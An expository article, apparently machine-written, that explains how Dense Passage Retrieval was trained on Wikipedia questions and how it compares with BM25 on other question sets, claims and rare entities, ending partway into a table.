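# Dense passage retrieval trained on Wikipedia, and how it transfers to claims and web evidence

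## Searching a text collection by words and by meaning

Text retrieval means finding the parts of a large body of text that are relevant to a query. Search engines are the most familiar example. Question-answering and fact-checking systems also rely on it to find sources before they answer a question or judge a statement. These systems usually split their texts into passages of about 100 words, and a search returns whole passages. The full set of passages is called the corpus.

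The two main ways to search a corpus are sparse and dense retrieval. Sparse retrieval matches words and gives rare words more weight; its standard formula, BM25, dates from the 1990s. Dense retrieval uses a neural network, the encoder, to turn the query and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers), and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known dense system, the Dense Passage Retriever (DPR). DPR was trained on questions answered in Wikipedia, and it beat BM25 by a wide margin on most such questions. But models of this kind often lose to BM25 when the query is a claim or concerns a rare subject, or when the corpus is the open web. The cause may be the wording of the query, the kind of document, the size of the corpus, or the way the test counts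 a hit. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how both kinds of search work.

### The retriever and the reader

Karpukhin and colleagues give the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" Somewhere in a large corpus is a passage that answers it, slightly shortened here: "Sala Baker played the villain Sauron in the Lord of the Rings films." A careful model could find the answer in that sentence, but running it on millions of passages for every question would be impractical. Systems therefore work in two steps. A retriever searches the whole corpus with little computation and returns a short list, typically 20 to 100 passages. A second model, the reader, then processes those passages more closely. DPR's reader scores each passage for how likely it is to contain the answer, scores the spans of text within it, and returns the best span from the best passage, here "Sauron".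 In fact-checking, the second model returns a verdict instead of an answer.

If the Sauron passage is not on the short list, the reader cannot find the answer. Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate this problem with SQuAD, a reading test that supplies the right Wikipedia paragraph with each question. Accuracy falls from above 80% to below 40% when a system has to find the paragraph itself.

### Matching words: BM25

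BM25 gives a passage p a score for a query q by adding up one contribution for each query word t that occurs in the passage:

score(q, p) = sum over t of idf(t) × tf × (k1 + 1) / (tf + k1 × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg))

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the length of the passage in words, and Lavg is the average length of a passage in the corpus. The factor idf(t), short for inverse document frequency, makes rare words count for more. *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020), a study of matching receipt lines to products, has it in the form used by Lucene, a widely used open-source search library:

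idf(t) = log(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

N is the number of passages in the corpus and n the number that contain the word. The older form lacks the "1 +". Without it, a word found in 900,000 of a million passages gets a weight of about −2.2 instead of 0.1, so a match on "the" would lower a passage's score.

The two remaining letters, k1 and b, are settings. k1 controls how quickly the benefit of repeating a word levels off. At k1 = 0.9, the value in the DPR experiments, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length contributes 1 times its idf. Two occurrences contribute 1.31 times and ten contribute 1.74 times, and the multiple stays below 1.9 however often the word occurs. b controls how much the score is lowered for long passages, which contain more words of every sort. At b = 0 length makes no difference; the DPR experiments used 0.4.

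In the Sauron question, "who", "is", "the", "in" and "of" can be ignored because they occur in nearly every passage and add almost nothing to the score. That leaves "bad", "guy", "lord" and "rings". In a hypothetical corpus of a million passages averaging 20 words, "bad" and "lord" each occur in 10,000 passages, and "guy" and "rings" each occur in 5,000. With natural logarithms, the idf weights are 4.605 for the first pair and 5.298 for the second. The Sauron passage competes with an invented one: "The actor often played the bad guy in crime films, and critics praised one bad guy role above the rest."

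| | Sauron passage | Crime-film passage |
|---|---|---|
| Query words it contains | lord, rings | bad, guy |
| Occurrences of each | 1 | 2 |
| Length in words | 13 | 20 |
| Sum of the idf weights | 9.903 | 9.903 |
| Multiplier from tf and length | 1.071 | 1.310 |
| Score | 10.6 | 13.0 |

The wrong passage ranks first, but it would have scored 9.9 and ranked below the right one if it had used the words "bad guy" only once at the same length. The ranking therefore depends on an incidental choice of wording. The formula does not connect "villain" with "bad guy", which information retrieval researchers call the vocabulary mismatch problem. It also does not account for word order.

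*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2021) describes BM25 as a family of related formulas, so two papers that report "BM25" may have used different formulas. The choice of formula seems to matter little. *BM25S* (2024), a paper on a fast implementation, lists average scores between 39.5 and 39.9 out of 100 for three variants on the same datasets. How the software splits words, strips endings and cleans up web pages can matter more.

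### Matching vectors

DPR has one encoder for questions and another for passages. Both start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and each turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers. Training adjusts the encoders so that a question's vector is close to the vectors of passages that answer it. Closeness is measured by the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. In an invented example with three numbers instead of 768, the question is (0.8, 0.5, 0.1), the Sauron passage is (0.7, 0.6, 0.0) and the crime-film passage is (0.6, −0.4, 0.3). The Sauron passage scores 0.56 + 0.30 + 0.00 = 0.86, and the crime-film passage scores 0.48 − 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.31. The Sauron passage can score higher even if it shares no words with the question.

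The BM25 score can also be written as an inner product of two vectors, as Lin and colleagues note. Each word in the vocabulary has its own position, so the vectors are very long and almost entirely zeros, which is why they are called sparse. DPR's vectors are called dense because they are short and mostly nonzero.

A passage's vector depends only on the passage, so the system can compute and store all the passage vectors before any question arrives. For each question, it runs a neural network on the question alone, then searches for the passage vectors that have the largest inner products with the question's vector. A model that reads the question and the passage together can judge the match better, but its output depends on both, so it would have to run once per passage for every new question. Such models serve as rerankers, which reorder a short list retrieved by a faster method.

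Karpukhin and colleagues measured how long it takes to prepare a collection for search. Computing vectors for 21 million passages took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and building the index in FAISS, an open-source library for searching vectors, took another 8.5 hours. Building Lucene's word index took about half an hour. DPR then processed 995 questions a second, compared with 23.7 per processor thread for BM25, but the vector index was in memory and the word index was on disk, so the speeds are not directly comparable. Retraining the passage encoder also makes every stored vector obsolete.

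Two examples from Karpukhin and colleagues show how each method can fail. For a question about the body of water between England and Ireland, BM25's top passage was about British Cycling and its regional bodies, and it mentioned "England" and "Ireland" repeatedly. DPR returned a passage on the Irish Sea. For "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?", BM25 found a passage naming the actor, Paul Kaye, while DPR returned the biography of a Norwegian who had once played Thor Heyerdahl. The researchers suggest that dense vectors may lack the capacity to represent rare, distinctive phrases.

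### The recurring datasets

DPR's corpus is the English Wikipedia as of December 20, 2018. Karpukhin and colleagues removed tables, lists and information boxes, then cut the articles into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each preceded by its article's title.

Natural Questions consists of real Google searches for which annotators marked the answer in a Wikipedia article. More than one test goes by that name. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of 18 search datasets, pairs the questions with 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, about an eighth as many as DPR uses. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains some 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts, with supporting documents that were gathered separately.

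MS MARCO (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) takes its passages from the web instead of Wikipedia. Its questions are Bing searches with the typing errors left in, for example "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada". The corpus has 8,841,823 passages from about 3.6 million web documents that Bing retrieved for these questions. Human editors wrote the answers and marked the passages they used, but they did not have to mark every passage they could have used.

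For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote short claims based on sentences from the introductions of Wikipedia pages, then altered the claims by negating them, swapping a name, or making them more general or more specific. In a separate task, annotators labeled the resulting 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or not enough information.

### How a ranking gets its score

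Suppose three passages in a corpus are relevant to a query, and a system's first ten results include two of them, at ranks 2 and 5.

Top-k accuracy is the share of queries for which the first k results include at least one right passage. The query here scores 0 for top-1 and 1 for top-5. In open-domain question answering, a passage counts as right if it contains the answer string, so a passage that mentions Sauron in an article about video games would count for the question above, even if it doesn't identify him as the villain.

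Recall at k is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the first k results. Here it is 2/3 at k = 10 and 1/3 at k = 2. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* that some papers on dense retrieval report top-k accuracy as Recall@k, so a table labelled Recall@k may show either measure.

MRR at 10, the mean reciprocal rank, gives each query a score of 1 divided by the rank of its first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the first ten, and averages the scores. The example scores 1/2 because its first relevant passage is at rank 2. If a second query has its first relevant passage at rank 1 and a third has none in the first ten, the mean is (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

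nDCG at 10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) credits every relevant passage but gives less credit lower down. When relevance is a plain yes or no, a relevant passage at rank i earns 1 / log2(i + 1). Ranks 2 and 5 earn 0.631 and 0.387, together 1.018. A perfect ranking would have the three relevant passages at ranks 1, 2 and 3 and earn 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131. The score is the ratio, 0.48. Thakur and colleagues chose this measure for BEIR because it also works where annotators grade relevance in several steps.

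Every measure except the string test depends on someone having marked the relevant passages, and standard software counts unmarked passages as wrong. Lin and colleagues warn that if annotators looked only at passages found by word-matching systems, a system that finds good passages by other means will score badly. MS MARCO has only about one marked passage per question, so many good passages may be unmarked. Lin and colleagues also call it "entirely meaningless" to compare scores from different test collections. A fair comparison runs both systems on the same corpus and queries, but even then the baseline can vary between implementations. On MS MARCO, one implementation of BM25 reaches an MRR at 10 of 0.186 and another only 0.165.

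### Claims as search queries

Unlike the question "Where was the 8th Dalai Lama born?", the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" has no question word and no missing place name for a passage to supply. An encoder trained on questions will have had few queries of this form in its training data. The claim is also false, so the evidence needed to check it will contradict it.

Thorne and colleagues point out that a question usually contains the information needed to identify its answer, whereas a false claim often omits the facts that refute it. Their example for the Fiji claim is the refuting sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island", which never mentions Fiji. A passage naming Viti Levu as Fiji's largest island would also refute the claim, without mentioning Kauai. Different parts of a false claim can therefore lead to two different pages, either of which may hold the evidence. *The Fact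 Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), on the first FEVER competition, makes the same contrast with question answering, noting that systems must reason about information that the claim does not contain.

Some claims require evidence from more than one passage. To confirm that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States, a system needs one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another on the county's population, which may not mention the riots. In FEVER, 12.15% of claims require evidence from more than one page.

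A sentence can be close in topic to a claim without settling whether the claim is true. "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer" seems to refute "Shakira is Canadian", but under the FEVER guidelines the correct label is "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships.

A claim has no answer string to look for in retrieved passages, so tests of claim retrieval have to rely on evidence marked by annotators. In FEVER, those annotations are incomplete. When Thorne and colleagues asked expert annotators to search all of Wikipedia with no time limit, they found that the ordinary annotators had identified 72.36% of the evidence the experts found. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them from lists of his films. A test built on the ordinary annotations would give a retriever no credit for returning one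 of those sentences, even though it is good evidence.

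## How DPR learned to match questions to Wikipedia passages

In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) presented ORQA, the first dense retriever to beat word matching on open-domain questions. Before training on questions, its encoders went through an extra, compute-intensive round of training to pick out the Wikipedia passage a given sentence came from. To test whether this step was necessary, Karpukhin and colleagues trained DPR from plain BERT using only existing pairs of questions and passages, and focused mainly on choosing which wrong passages to train against. DPR's final answer matched a reference answer for 41.5% of the Natural Questions test set, against 33.3% for ORQA.

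### The training pairs

Each training example consists of a question, a passage that answers it (the positive) and some passages that don't (the negatives). In Natural Questions, annotators had marked the paragraph that answered each question. Karpukhin and colleagues looked for the same text among their 100-word passages and dropped the question if they couldn't find it, either because Wikipedia had changed or the text had been processed differently. That cut the training set from 79,168 questions to 58,880.

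TriviaQA and two smaller datasets, WebQuestions (questions from Google's search suggestions) and CuratedTREC (questions from the logs of older search engines and similar sources), supply only questions and answers. For these, the researchers ran BM25 and took the highest-ranked passage containing the answer string as the correct one. They discarded the question if none of the top 100 passages contained the answer. As a result, the correct passages for a large part of DPR's training data came from BM25, and the data left out questions on which word matching failed completely.

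A passage picked this way may contain the answer string without answering the question, a weakness that top-k accuracy shares. Such mistakes seem to have reduced accuracy only slightly. When Karpukhin and colleagues retrained DPR on Natural Questions with positives that BM25 had picked, top-20 accuracy on the development questions (a set held out for tuning) fell from 78.1% to 77.1%.

### The loss

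Training needs a number that says how badly the encoders did on an example. DPR's loss takes the score s of every candidate passage, which is the inner product of its vector with the question's, and computes

loss = −log( e^s(positive) / sum of e^s over all candidates )

The fraction can be read as the probability the model assigns to the right passage. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is near 0 when the right passage scores far above the rest and grows as the other passages' scores rise relative to its score.

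Suppose that at some point in training, the Sauron passage scores 2 for the Sauron question, a passage about the actor Paul Kaye scores 1 and one about the Irish Sea scores 0. The right passage then has a probability of 0.665, and the loss is 0.41. Now suppose we add the invented crime-film passage, which uses "bad guy" twice and never mentions Sauron, and it scores 1.9.

| Candidate | Score | e^score | Probability without the crime-film passage | Probability with it |
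|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron passage (right) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.415 |
| Crime-film passage | 1.9 | 6.69 | – | 0.376 |
| Paul Kaye passage | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0.153 |
| Irish Sea passage | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.056 |
| Loss | | | 0.41 | 0.88 |

The loss more than doubles. An irrelevant passage with a score of −1 would have raised it only to 0.44.

The probabilities also determine how strongly each passage affects the next adjustment of the encoders. The loss pushes a wrong passage's score down with a force equal to its probability, and the right passage's score up with a force equal to one minus its probability. In the example, the crime-film passage receives 0.376 of the total downward force of 0.585, or nearly two thirds. Because the score is an inner product, the adjustment moves the vectors of the question and the passage away from each other. The Irish Sea passage hardly moves because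 the encoders already separate it well from the question.

The loss depends only on the differences between passage scores. Adding 10 to all four scores would leave it unchanged, so a DPR score shows how a passage compares with others for the same question but has no fixed meaning as a degree of relevance. Every training example also contains a correct passage, so the encoders were never trained on questions that nothing in the corpus answers.

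### Where the wrong passages come from

A corpus of 21 million passages offers almost unlimited negatives, but the encoder has to process each one it uses, and memory on a graphics processor is limited. DPR gets about half of its negatives for free by reusing the positives of other questions. Training proceeds in batches, and within a batch every question is scored against every passage. With three questions the scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

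| Question | Sauron passage | Irish Sea passage | Paul Kaye passage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings? | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| What is the body of water between England and Ireland? | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones? | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 |

The score matrix is S = QPᵀ, where Q holds the question vectors and P the passage vectors. The scores for the right passages lie on the diagonal, and all other scores in a row are for negatives. The third row has the largest loss because the Sauron passage outscores the right one.

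Passages taken from other questions are mostly about unrelated topics, so they are easy to reject. Karpukhin and colleagues therefore added one hard negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranked high but that did not contain the answer. The crime-film passage is one example. Each hard negative also serves as a negative for all the other questions in the batch. At DPR's batch size of 128, the encoders process 128 questions and 256 passages. Scoring every pair produces 32,768 scores and gives each question 255 negatives. Without sharing, 255 negatives per question would require encoding 32,768 passages.

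The encoders plausibly learn different things from the two kinds of negatives. They can usually reject a borrowed passage by recognising its topic. To reject the crime-film passage, they must give little weight to a shared phrase and more to what the question asks for.

### What each training choice contributed

Karpukhin and colleagues tested these choices on the Natural Questions development set. A "gold" negative is the positive passage for another question.

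| Negatives per question | Top-5 | Top-20 | Top-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 random passages | 47.0 | 64.3 | 77.8 |
| 7 BM25 passages | 50.0 | 63.3 | 74.8 |
| 7 gold, from the whole training set | 42.6 | 63.1 | 78.3 |
| 7 gold, from the same batch | 51.1 | 69.1 | 80.8 |
| 31 gold, from the same batch | 52.1 | 70.8 | 82.1 |
| 127 gold, from the same batch | 55.8 | 73.0 | 83.1 |
| 127 gold and 128 BM25, from the same batch | 65.8 | 78.0 | 84.9 |

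Taking the seven gold negatives from the same batch instead of the whole training set raised top-20 accuracy by six points. The researchers suggest, without testing it, that the larger number of question-passage pairs explains the gain. Going from 7 to 127 negatives added another four points, and the BM25 negatives added five. They helped most near the top of the ranking, adding ten points at top-5 but less than two at top-100. A second BM25 negative per question didn't help, and with a smaller batch it lowered top-20 accuracy from 77.3% to 76.4%.

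The choice of similarity function and loss mattered less. Euclidean distance worked about as well as the inner product, while cosine similarity did worse. A triplet loss, which compares the right passage with one wrong passage at a time, gave similar results.

DPR's largest training setting compares each question with 255 wrong passages (negatives), whereas a search covers some 21 million passages. *RocketQA* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2020) tried to narrow this gap by sharing passage vectors among graphics processors. Eight processors with 64 questions each would then supply 511 negatives per question instead of 63.

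They also pointed out that a hard negative may be relevant even though nobody has marked it as such. When they checked highly ranked but unmarked passages in MS MARCO by hand, 70% were relevant. DPR largely avoids this problem by rejecting any hard negative that contains the answer string. That filter works only for questions with short answers, as Qu and colleagues note, so it doesn't work for claims.

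### Results on five sets of questions

On the Natural Questions test set, DPR found a passage with the answer among its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. Karpukhin and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more datasets and trained a single model, DPR-Multi (QA), on all five except SQuAD. They also reported that DPR overtook BM25 on the development questions after training on only 1,000 examples, and kept improving as the training set grew to the full 59,000.

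The BM25 scores published with DPR were too low, however. In *Another Look at DPR*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2022) retrained DPR, tested the released models with their own search software, and reproduced DPR's results almost exactly. Their BM25 beat the published one on every dataset, by nearly seven points on average in top-20 accuracy. They couldn't find out why, because the DPR team had not released its BM25 code. The table gives top-20 accuracy, and its hybrid rows combine BM25 with DPR-Multi (QA).

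| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | CuratedTREC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, Karpukhin and colleagues | 59.1 | 66.9 | 55.0 | 70.9 | 68.8 |
| BM25, Ma and colleagues | 62.9 | 76.4 | 62.4 | 80.7 | 71.1 |
| DPR trained on the same dataset | 78.4 | 79.4 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 63.2 |
| DPR-Multi (QA) | 79.4 | 78.8 | 75.0 | 89.1 | 51.6 |
| Hybrid, Karpukhin and colleagues | 78.0 | 79.9 | 74.7 | 88.5 | 66.2 |
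| Hybrid, Ma and colleagues | 82.7 | 82.3 | 77.5 | 89.6 | 75.0 |

Against the better baseline, DPR's lead on Natural Questions shrinks from 19 points to about 15, which is still very large. On TriviaQA it shrinks from 12.5 to 3. On CuratedTREC, the single-dataset model falls a point behind BM25, but Ma and colleagues got 85.1% when they retrained it, so results from only 1,125 training questions are weak evidence either way. The finding about 1,000 examples also used the original baseline, so the margin there may be smaller than it looked.

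Weak baselines of this kind are still in use. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) compared two common BM25 implementations on seven collections and found that one scored 0.01 to 0.20 lower than the other in nDCG at 10. On a collection of COVID-19 research, they scored 0.459 and 0.656.

DPR's better retrieval only partly carried over to final answers. In the original experiments, the reader gave an exactly matching answer for 41.5% of Natural Questions with DPR's passages and 32.6% with BM25's. Ma and colleagues got 41.2% and 36.3%. On TriviaQA, DPR led 56.8% to 52.4% in the original experiments but trailed 57.5% to 58.8% in Ma and colleagues' experiments, even though it still retrieved slightly better. Evidently, the reader cannot always extract the answer from a passage that contains the answer string.

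#### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Some of the questions used to test DPR closely resemble questions it was trained on. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) had annotators compare 1,000 Natural Questions test items with the training set and found that 32.5% had a near-duplicate there. For example, "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" is in the test set and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" is in the training set. The full DPR system correctly answered 69.4% of the duplicated questions, but 19.3% of those where both the question and the answer were new. Lewis and colleagues also built a system that uses DPR's question encoder to find the most similar training question and returns its answer, without reading any passages. It answered 26.7% of the whole test set correctly.

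Those scores are for final answers, and retrieval holds up much better. In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) found that DPR's top-20 accuracy was 89.5% on questions that overlapped with training questions, 75.4% on questions naming an entity absent from the training questions, and 74.7% on questions that combined familiar elements in a new way. They did not score BM25 on the same groups, so the share of DPR's lead that comes from repetition is unknown. But 75% is well above the 62.9% that BM25 reached on the whole test set, so repetition is unlikely to explain most of the lead. An entity absent from the training questions may still be well known, though, and rare names are a harder test.

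### Combining DPR with BM25

Karpukhin and colleagues also tried a hybrid of BM25 and DPR. They merged the top 2,000 passages from each method and ranked them by the BM25 score plus 1.1 times the DPR score. With DPR models trained on one dataset each, the hybrid lowered top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions from 78.4% to 76.6% but raised it on CuratedTREC from 79.8% to 85.2%.

Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found that the hybrid beat both of its components on all five datasets when they used a stronger BM25 and tuned the weight for each dataset. The gains were statistically significant everywhere except at top-20 on CuratedTREC. DPR and BM25 find largely different passages. On Natural Questions, the passages common to both top-20 lists make up 6.1% of all the passages in the two lists, or roughly two shared passages out of twenty. DPR's score always has a weight of 1, while the tuned weight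 on BM25's score is 0.3 on WebQuestions and 28 on SQuAD. Someone who applies a hybrid to a new kind of query has no tuned weight to start from.

### Why Wikipedia suited DPR

The test questions were chosen so that Wikipedia would almost certainly contain the answers. For *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues started with Google queries of at least eight words that several people had entered, and kept a query only if a Wikipedia page was among Google's top five results. Annotators then looked for the answer on that page, and found a short answer or a yes or no for 36% of the examples. For the open-domain version, Lee and colleagues kept only questions with short answers of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words). Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that the restriction to Wikipedia may introduce bias.

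The corpus was also unusually uniform, because the clean-up had left only ordinary prose in passages of equal length. Karpukhin and colleagues had tried natural paragraphs in early trials and found that fixed-length blocks worked better for both retrieval and question answering. The encoder trained on passages from the same Wikipedia snapshot that it later searched, and it never had to handle menus, advertisements or pages in an unfamiliar style.

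Putting the article title in front of each passage probably helped too. A 100-word block from the middle of a biography may refer to its subject only as "he", so the title is needed to identify him. Wikipedia titles nearly always name the thing described, and factual questions tend to mention that name. Web page titles are less dependable, and DPR's reliance on titles becomes a weakness in larger collections.

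Karpukhin and colleagues did not vary these conditions one at a time, so the effect of each is unknown. BM25 searched the same clean corpus, but DPR had the advantage of matched training and testing.

### SQuAD and shared wording

SQuAD is the exception. DPR trained on SQuAD's own questions reached 63.2% at top-20, below both the original BM25 score of 68.8% and the later one of 71.1%. SQuAD had 70,096 training questions, more than Natural Questions, so a shortage of examples can't be the reason.

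The annotators who wrote SQuAD's questions did so while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph, and they tended to reuse its words. One question asks which AAA auto club, other than the one in Southern California, "chose to simplify the divide". People are unlikely to type this into a search engine, and the phrase makes little sense without the paragraph. But the question suits BM25 well, because its unusual combination of words makes the source paragraph easy to find.

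Lee and colleagues sorted the datasets by what the question writers knew. The writers for Natural Questions, WebQuestions and CuratedTREC were looking for an answer, TriviaQA's already knew it, and SQuAD's had both the answer and the passage. ORQA beat BM25 by 6 to 19 points of answer accuracy on the first three datasets and lost to it on TriviaQA and SQuAD. DPR's results against the stronger BM25 follow a similar order. It led by about 15 points on Natural Questions, 11 on WebQuestions and 3 on TriviaQA, and trailed by 8 on SQuAD.

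Another possible explanation is that SQuAD's questions come from only 536 articles, so a retriever trained on them sees only a small part of Wikipedia. ORQA's scores support this explanation. Its answer accuracy fell from 26.5% on questions held back from SQuAD's training set to 20.2% on the test set, while a BM25 system's rose from 28.1% to 33.2%. But the narrow choice of articles can't fully explain the results, since DPR-Multi (QA), which was trained without SQuAD questions, did even worse at 51.6%. Shared wording and narrow training data probably both contributed.

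Dense vectors can represent shared wording if training encourages it. Lee and colleagues varied how often they deleted the query sentence from its own passage during ORQA's pretraining, and settled on 90% of the time. When they always deleted it, the encoders never learned that matching words are a useful signal, and accuracy on Natural Questions was almost 10 points lower. Never deleting it lowered accuracy by 6 points, to about BM25's level.

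*Questions Are All You Need to Train a Dense Passage Retriever* (Sachan, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) lists a version of DPR that was pretrained differently before it was trained on SQuAD and reached 73.1%, two points above BM25. DPR's weaker result on SQuAD therefore comes at least partly from how it was trained, and is not a fixed limit of vectors of this size.

### New questions, same passages

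Karpukhin and colleagues tested transfer once, by training DPR only on Natural Questions and applying it, without further training, to WebQuestions and CuratedTREC. Its top-20 accuracy was 69.9% and 86.3%, three to five points below the best models trained with questions from those datasets (75.0% and 89.1%) and about 15 points above their BM25 baseline (55.0% and 70.9%). They concluded that DPR "generalizes well". Its lead is smaller, at 7.5 and 5.6 points, over the BM25 of Ma and colleagues, which scores 62.4% and 80.7%.

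In this test, DPR searched the same 21 million passages with the same stored vectors, and only the questions and their vectors were new. The new questions were also similar to the old ones, since all three datasets consist largely of short factual questions from people who used a search engine because they didn't know the answer. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well DPR would work on claims or on a corpus of web pages.

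Sachan and colleagues report results for the same kind of transfer to questions whose writers knew the answer. DPR trained on Natural Questions reaches 48.9% on SQuAD, compared with 71.1% for BM25, and 69.0% on TriviaQA, compared with 76.4% for BM25. Training DPR on TriviaQA's own questions raises its score there to 79.4%, above BM25. Both TriviaQA runs of DPR use the same corpus, passage format and scoring, so the difference comes from the training questions and their paired passages.

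The size of this penalty also depends on the training method. Sachan and colleagues trained a retriever of the same size on the same Natural Questions, but without marked passages. A large language model estimated how likely the question was given each retrieved passage, and the retriever learned to rank passages by those estimates. It reached 79.8% on TriviaQA, three points above BM25, but still trailed BM25 on SQuAD, 68.0% to 71.1%.

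## Simple questions about rare people and places

Most questions in DPR's original tests resembled those in its training set. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) kept DPR's 21 million Wikipedia passages and changed only the questions. Each new question asks for one fact about a named person, place, organisation or work (an "entity"), such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" Because the passages are the same, neither their type nor their number can explain a change in the scores.

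### EntityQuestions

The EntityQuestions test uses facts from Wikidata, a free database that records each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Arve Furset, place of birth, Askvoll". Sciavolino and colleagues chose 24 relations and wrote a question template for each, such as "Where was [E] born?", where [E] stands for the subject's name. They took facts only from T-REx, a dataset that pairs Wikidata facts with Wikipedia sentences expressing them, so Wikipedia should contain the answers. They left out relations with very few possible answers, such as gender, because these would have made the string test unreliable. They sampled up to 1,000 facts per relation, and the overall score is the plain average of the 24 accuracies. The table gives top-20 accuracy, with Natural Questions for comparison.

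| | DPR trained on Natural Questions | DPR-Multi (QA) | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1 | 79.4 | 64.4 |
| EntityQuestions, all 24 relations | 49.7 | 56.7 | 72.0 |
| Who is [E]'s child? | 19.2 | 33.8 | 85.0 |
| Where was [E] born? | 25.4 | 41.8 | 75.3 |
| Who is [E] married to? | 35.6 | 48.1 | 89.7 |
| Who was [E] created by? | 54.1 | 57.7 | 72.6 |
| Where is the headquarter of [E]? | 70.0 | 72.0 | 85.0 |
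| Who is the author of [E]? | 75.7 | 77.8 | 73.0 |

The DPR model trained on Natural Questions beats BM25 on only three of the 24 relations, by less than three points each time. Its largest losses are on questions about people. REALM, another dense retriever from 2020, was also pretrained to restore important spans of text that had been hidden, but it still trailed BM25, scoring 59.9% against 79.5% on the same, longer text blocks.

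These questions are close to ideal for BM25. "Furset" occurs in very few passages, so its idf weight is large, and a passage that contains it is probably about the right person. DPR tends to return passages about the wrong subject, often one with a similar name or background. For Arve Furset, a Norwegian composer, its top passage was about Gard Agdi, a figure in a legendary Norse genealogy, and its third was about a sailor known as Arvid Noe. For "Where was Mason Proper founded?", about a rock band from Michigan, it returned passages on George Mason and the history of Freemasonry. For the television series "Veep", it returned a passage on Beep the Meep, an alien from a Doctor Who comic.

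### Rare names and unfamiliar relations

DPR could fail on a simple question because of the name in it or the pattern around the name. To test the effect of the name, Sciavolino and colleagues collected the Wikidata facts for a relation and sorted them by how many Wikipedia links point to the subject. They then split the list into eight groups with roughly equal total links, so the first group holds a few famous subjects and the last holds many obscure ones. DPR did well on the most common subjects but quickly got worse as subjects became rarer, which the researchers call popularity bias. BM25 was much less sensitive to popularity. Among similarly popular subjects, DPR also did better on those that had appeared in its training questions than on randomly chosen ones.

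Training DPR further on a single question pattern, with up to 8,000 facts for one relation, raised its top-20 accuracy on "Where was [E] born?" from 25.4% to 73.9%, just below BM25's 75.3%. The training facts shared no words with the test facts, so every name in the test was new. The exact wording of the template hardly mattered, since training on "What is the birthplace of [E]?" and testing on "Where was [E] born?" gave 74.7%.

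So a rare name causes trouble mainly when the question also asks for something that training did not cover. This helps reconcile EntityQuestions with Liu and colleagues' finding that DPR handles new names in Natural Questions fairly well. Those test questions share patterns with the training set, such as "who plays [entity] in [entity]". Liu and colleagues also found that a question-answering system using DPR's passages was right more often when the question's pattern was more common in training. When they replaced new names with familiar ones in 100 questions and their passages, 73% of the system's answers stayed the same. That experiment tests how the system reads passages, not how DPR finds them, but it also suggests that an unfamiliar name is not an obstacle in itself.

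### How much repetition explains

Overlap between training and test questions is the most extreme form of familiarity. Lewis and colleagues used a program to check whether each test answer also occurs as an answer in the training set, and found that 63.6% do in Natural Questions, 71.7% in TriviaQA and 57.9% in WebQuestions. To find repeated questions, annotators compared each sampled test question with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. Near-duplicates made up 33.6% of the sample in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions, similar to the share in Natural Questions. Lewis and colleagues examined 100 duplicates more closely, and 81 differed from the training question by only a word or two. The DPR system answered 34.6% of Natural Questions correctly when only the answer had occurred in training, about half its score on repeated questions.

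The effect on retrieval is smaller. By the scores that Liu and colleagues report, dropping the overlapping questions would lower DPR's top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions by about five points, from about 80% to about 75%. The same model's accuracy is thirty points lower on EntityQuestions. Most of that larger drop must come from losing less direct kinds of familiarity, such as common question patterns and well-known subjects, which the training and test sets of Natural Questions share even where no question repeats.

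*Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models* (2022) resampled training and test data so that the test queries either resembled the training queries or differed from them. Dense retrieval was much less accurate on the dissimilar queries. ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for each word piece in a passage instead of one for the whole passage, held up well.

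### Why the passage encoder matters more

Sciavolino and colleagues next trained only one of DPR's two encoders on the new questions and left the other as it was.

| | Where was [E] born? | Where is the headquarter of [E]? | Who was [E] created by? |
|---|---|---|---|
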